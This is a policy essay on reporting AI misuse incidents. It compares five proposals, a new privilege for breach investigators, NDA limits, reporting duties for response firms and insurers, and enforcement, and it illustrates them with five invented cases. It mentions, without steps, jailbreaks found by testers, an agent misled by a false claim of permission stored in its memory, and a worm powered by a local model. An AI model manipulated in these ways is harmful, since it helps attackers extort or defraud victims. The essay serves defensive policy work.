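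It is hard to tell how many reports California has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout had clearly met the threshold. The first annual summary could be almost empty, and if it lists only one incident, readers may be able to guess which developer was involved. If it lists none, they won't know whether the year was safe, developers didn't report incidents, or everything that happened fell below the threshold.

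## What could apply to AI misuse

The main proposals for AI incident reporting focus on developers, and on either catastrophes or agents that act without instruction. They would need adapting before they could help a victim of AI misuse such as a haulage company. Most also leave out the law firms, incident response firms and insurers that hold the victim's side of the information.

### Five proposals compared

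Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI brief prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach, makes seven recommendations, including independent investigations and rules on which records developers must keep. Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) builds on the safety argument that a developer would write before release, and would give a government agency strong powers. The table compares these two with Arnold and Llerena's article on the Hugging Face breach, Wei and Heim's study of nine American industries, and the Frontier Model Forum's case for narrow duties.

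| Proposal | What triggers a report | Near misses | Deadline | Who reads it | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Incidents, including those in training, testing and internal use | Compulsory | Early, with a trial safe harbour as the incentive | Authorities, with lessons going to the whole industry | Independent investigators, if the event is serious enough |
| Arnold and Llerena | Whatever is most likely to change people's view of the risks | Partly compulsory, since harm isn't necessary | A short notice first if speed would hamper repairs, details later | Officials, allies, companies at risk, sometimes the public | Agencies, helped by outside auditors |
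| Wei and Heim | Depends on whether the goal is learning or accountability | Usually voluntary in other industries | Not one of their seven design choices | Possibly a separate system for each goal | Audits are one option |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens the developer's safety argument | Compulsory | 24 hours after discovery | One government agency | That agency, with extensive access to the model |
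| Frontier Model Forum | Precisely defined harms | Voluntary sharing | Long enough for proper analysis | An authority for reports, other developers for warnings | Mainly the developer |

The reporting triggers proposed by Ortega and by Arnold and Llerena both favour surprising incidents. Under Ortega's, the developer would have to report the haulage robbery if it had claimed that its agent couldn't help an amateur break in. The developer might then change its argument to say that amateurs can misuse the agent but monitoring will catch them within three days. If monitoring caught the next robber on the third day, the new argument would still hold and the developer wouldn't have to report the robbery. Arnold and Llerena likewise expect some types of event to matter less once people understand them. This is a sensible way to learn about new dangers, but it would undercount extortion cases, because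 developers would stop reporting them as the crime became common.

The Forum warns that vague definitions lead companies to report differently. Arnold and Llerena's trigger is open to that criticism, because six developers could easily disagree about what would change an official's mind. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition through rules, which would help once the agency had seen enough cases to write good ones.

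The sharpest disagreement is over near misses. Near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, which supports the Forum's position. But a pilot volunteers a report partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend the pilot's licence. A developer that blocks a request for help with a pathogen and tells nobody has usually broken no rule, so a regulator has no penalty to waive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as an incentive that governments can offer in exchange for openness, but immunity is worth little to a company that doesn't fear a penalty. For stopped attempts at serious misuse, a duty to report would therefore probably produce more reports than GovAI's safe harbour could alone.

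Wei and Heim make the best case for collecting reports from more groups of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different jobs in aviation. Reports of harm from pesticides come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because no single group sees all of it. No single group sees all AI misuse either. Reports about misuse should also be kept from whoever fines developers, since few reporting systems work for both learning and punishment.

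Under Ortega's proposal, the agency could order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards after investigating one company's incident, which would suit a small industry. If it learned that the haulage robber's agent had kept a false claim of permission in memory, it could require every developer to check for the same weakness without revealing whose agent had failed. But if the agency's diagnosis were wrong, it would pass the mistake on to every developer. Ortega also limits the regime to extreme threats to national security, so it would need a wider scope to cover ordinary extortion.

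### Protecting what investigators write

A duty to report achieves little if breach counsel has told investigators to write nothing down. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that doesn't depend on hiring a lawyer. It would cover a company's response from the break-in onward, including emails among its technical staff. The company could show its investigators' report to an insurer, regulator or supplier without losing protection. Insurers could then insist on seeing the report before paying a claim. Today, that demand might expose their own customers to a lawsuit.

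Two earlier proposals, from the law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would also have protected security work done before a break-in. Schwarcz and colleagues reject that part because almost all their interviewees said confidentiality worries barely affected such work, and because companies might have hidden ordinary server logs by having consultants produce them. Both proposals also kept most of the usual rules on losing privilege, so a company could still have lost protection by sending a report to its insurer.

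A second change would protect repairs made after a break-in. American courts already restrict the use of safety improvements made after an accident as evidence of fault, and Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a similar rule for break-ins. If the haulage company added a second login code after the robbery, its staff couldn't use that in court to show that the old system was inadequate. The privilege alone might not keep this evidence out, because the new login code is a fact rather than a communication.

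In return, companies would have to produce more evidence. The simpler version of this requirement would extend CIRCIA's reporting duty to all severe cyber incidents. But the victim would still decide what to examine, and any uncollected evidence would be lost. A more ambitious version would follow the payment-card industry, which requires a certified investigator to establish the facts. An independent company or automated tool would preserve server logs and copies of disks, which people suing the victim could obtain.

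This exchange could still weaken victims' claims. Capital One's customers won access to a report that explained which defences had failed. Under the new privilege, they would instead have received evidence that they might have had to pay an expert to interpret. The haulage company's employees might drop a small claim rather than pay for that. Schwarcz and colleagues take the problem seriously because even a rare lawsuit can make other companies more careful. One of their suggestions is software that turns evidence into a partly automated report, which one forensic company had already demonstrated for hacked email accounts.

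The exchange seems worth making, because plaintiffs gain nothing from a right to demand reports that lawyers have stopped commissioning. But companies would probably lobby harder for the protection than for the duty. Zephyr Teachout complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies keep seeking special treatment, such as immunity from laws against collusion. One safeguard would be to protect a company's report only if the company had also preserved and filed the required evidence.

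The privilege would need another change to cover AI misuse. It applies when someone breaks into a company, and nobody broke into the developer in the haulage case, so the developer's own account of why its filter failed would be unprotected unless lawmakers extended the privilege to it. They would also have to extend the evidence duty to prompts, which only the developer holds. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data could do this if it covered customers' misuse as well as agents that act without instruction.

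### Reports that an NDA can't block

Even with a new privilege, the haulage company's investigator would be bound by an NDA. A statute could make such agreements unenforceable when they would stop someone from reporting AI misuse, or a flaw that enables it, to a named authority. SB 53 does something similar for a few of a developer's staff. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling the SEC about possible securities violations.

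For AI misuse, the clause should cover response firms, outside testers, insurers and people who have settled a claim, but it need not let them speak publicly. A tester could tell the authority which kind of safeguard failed and leave the exact wording of the jailbreak with the developer. A claimant could describe the attack without revealing the amount of the settlement.

The clause would help investigators less than testers. Investigators usually work for counsel, so the client's privilege could still keep their findings secret even if the NDA no longer did. Without the reform that Schwarcz and colleagues propose, the victim would also have good reason to object. And an investigator who shared findings under the clause might not be hired by that law firm again. A duty on every response firm would solve this last problem, because a lawyer couldn't avoid it by hiring a competitor.

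### Duties for response firms and insurers

It would be practical to give response firms such a duty because there are few of them. Insurers' lists named 151 in 2020, far fewer than the companies that might suffer a break-in. The firms could fill in a short form giving the month, the victim's industry and approximate size, how the intruder got in, and which defences were in place. They would also say whether they suspected AI was used, why, and whose model it was if they knew. Insurers rarely see technical reports, but they could add the ransom and the total cost.

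An authority should group reports about the same incident before deleting names, as NASA does. If response firms and insurers removed the victim's name before filing, the authority could count one incident as two. Some victims will dislike grouping first, since a few officials would briefly know who they were.

Matched records would also allow a capture-recapture estimate of the cases nobody reported. If response firms reported 300 intrusions in which they recognised AI, developers reported 400, and 60 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 2,000. That total would include intrusions with downloaded models, which their developers can't see, if response firms recognised those cases as often as other cases. They might recognise them less often, in which case 2,000 would be too low.

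### Five cases

Invented cases show what each route could contribute. The first is the haulage robbery. In the second, a man asks a model how to make a virus spread more easily, and the developer blocks him and bans his account. In the third, an outside tester bound by an NDA finds a jailbreak. In the fourth, a gang uses chatbots to run a fake investment club and takes $300 from each of 20,000 people. In the fifth, an intruder steals patient records from a chain of dental clinics with help from a model running on his own computer.

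The table assumes the reforms are in place, so developers must report misuse and near misses, response firms must file their forms, and NDAs can't block reports to the authority.

| Case | Breach notification | Threat-intelligence sharing | Protected reports from individuals and response firms | Compulsory reports from developers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with data theft | Staff learn which data the man took | Hauliers get his server address, developers his cover story | The authority learns how he got in and what he demanded | The authority learns what he told the agent and what it did | Possibly his identity, since he used a stolen key |
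| Biological attempt stopped by a ban | Nobody learns anything | Other developers learn what to watch for | The authority learns little unless an employee reports a concern | The authority learns what he asked for and whose account he used | Whether he meant harm or tried another model |
| Jailbreak found under an NDA | Nobody learns anything | Other developers learn of it if the first one tells them | The authority learns which safeguard failed | Possibly nothing, if nobody has used the jailbreak | Whether criminals found it first |
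| Mass scam on individuals | Nobody learns anything | Banks and developers may get the gang's account details | The authority hears from a few victims | The authority learns the script and how many people the gang contacted | The total loss and most victims' names |
| Intrusion with a downloadable model | Patients learn which data the man took | Other clinics get his server address | The authority learns how he got in and why investigators suspected AI | Nothing | The prompts, and perhaps which model he used |

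Without the reforms, the only near-certain disclosures would be the letters to the haulage company's staff and the dental patients. Any other disclosure would depend on someone being willing to share what they know.

Developers' reports would help the authority most in the haulage, virus and scam cases. Reports from response firms would add information about the dental case and the victim's side of the haulage case. The jailbreak case would require the NDA clause. Wei and Heim would call an unused jailbreak a hazard rather than a near miss, so a duty to report near misses wouldn't necessarily cover it. Ortega's trigger might cover it if the developer's safety argument relied on the safeguard that failed.

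The scam shows why complaints from the public aren't enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats citizen reporting as a separate method of collecting incidents, and a survey it described found only two organisations using it for AI. In the older research on consumer fraud, 4.8% of victims complained. At that rate, the authority would receive 960 reports of $300 losses from the gang's victims, and few would mention AI. The authority could connect these complaints if the developer's report gave it the name of the investment club and the messages the gang used.

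The dental case is the main argument against relying on developers alone. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available local models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. They argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI. Such reporting would help in the dental case if the intruder rented computing power from a company that kept records, but not if he used his own machine, in which case the response firm's account may be the only one.

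Compulsory reporting by developers and response firms to one confidential authority, combined with the NDA clause, therefore covers the most ground, producing some information in all five cases. Breach notification should continue because people need to know who has their data, but it covers no case that the other routes miss. Threat-intelligence sharing should also continue, because a company can warn others before it knows enough to file a report. A government that could adopt only one reform should start with compulsory reporting by developers, since it would learn about more kinds of misuse that way.

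### Cost, dangerous details and too many reports

The reporting itself would cost fairly little. If six developers each reported as many accounts as the 832 in Anthropic's study, they would file about 5,000 reports a year. An industry count cited by Schwarcz and colleagues found more than 4,000 cyber incidents coordinated by lawyers in 2018. If response firms also filed one report for each of those, the total would be about 9,000, fewer than NASA received in June 2026. Both figures leave out many cases, especially fraud, but even ten times that total would be fewer than NASA receives in a year.

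Investigations are the expensive part. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and used a model worth about $400,000, but examined only part of what had happened. An authority could afford independent investigations of a few serious cases each year, plus a random sample of ordinary ones to check whether the short forms were accurate.

Dangerous details need more protection than the total number of reports. A database containing every working jailbreak and every victim's unfixed weakness would attract the people it was meant to stop. The authority should leave jailbreak wording and biological methods with the developer and keep only a description of them. In the virus case, it mainly needs the man's identity and the general nature of his request. A few cleared specialists could inspect the rest on the developer's premises.

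Too many reports can hide the important ones, as the Frontier Model Forum says, but that doesn't mean all near-miss reporting should be voluntary. Developers could submit monthly totals for routine attempts they had stopped, and report biological misuse and confirmed harm to victims individually. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports where speed isn't essential. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

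The Forum also worries that companies will stop sharing warnings if doing so creates a duty to report. A narrow rule could prevent this by requiring only the developer whose service the attacker used to report the attack. Another developer that received a warning would not have to report anything unless it found the attacker on its own service.

### Weak enforcement

A developer can keep its number of reports low by not looking for misuse. Forms from response firms would be a partial check on this, because the authority could ask why a developer had not reported an attack that investigators had traced to its model.

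SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million. In Laube and Böhme's model, if filing a report costs a developer $100,000, that penalty is enough to make it report only if at least 9% of unreported cases are discovered. If investigators could identify the developer in only 2% of them, the penalty would have to be $4.9 million. More reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, which GovAI calls for, would therefore strengthen enforcement as well as help victims.

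Large penalties would still be unfair to a developer that had honestly missed an attack. It would be fairer to penalise a developer that ignored a specific request to search its logs or failed to keep legally required records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it.

Congress is considering regulators that could take on this work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.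 The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require frontier AI developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). None of these measures was law in early December. They will do little about cases like the dental one unless their final versions also cover response firms.

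The White House has meanwhile chosen incentives. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies have a year to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats by easing companies' liability. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says an earlier recommendation from the White House task force concerned regulatory liability. Relief from regulatory liability might reassure a developer worried about a federal agency, but it wouldn't stop the haulage company's employees from suing, so breach counsel would still have reason to advise silence.
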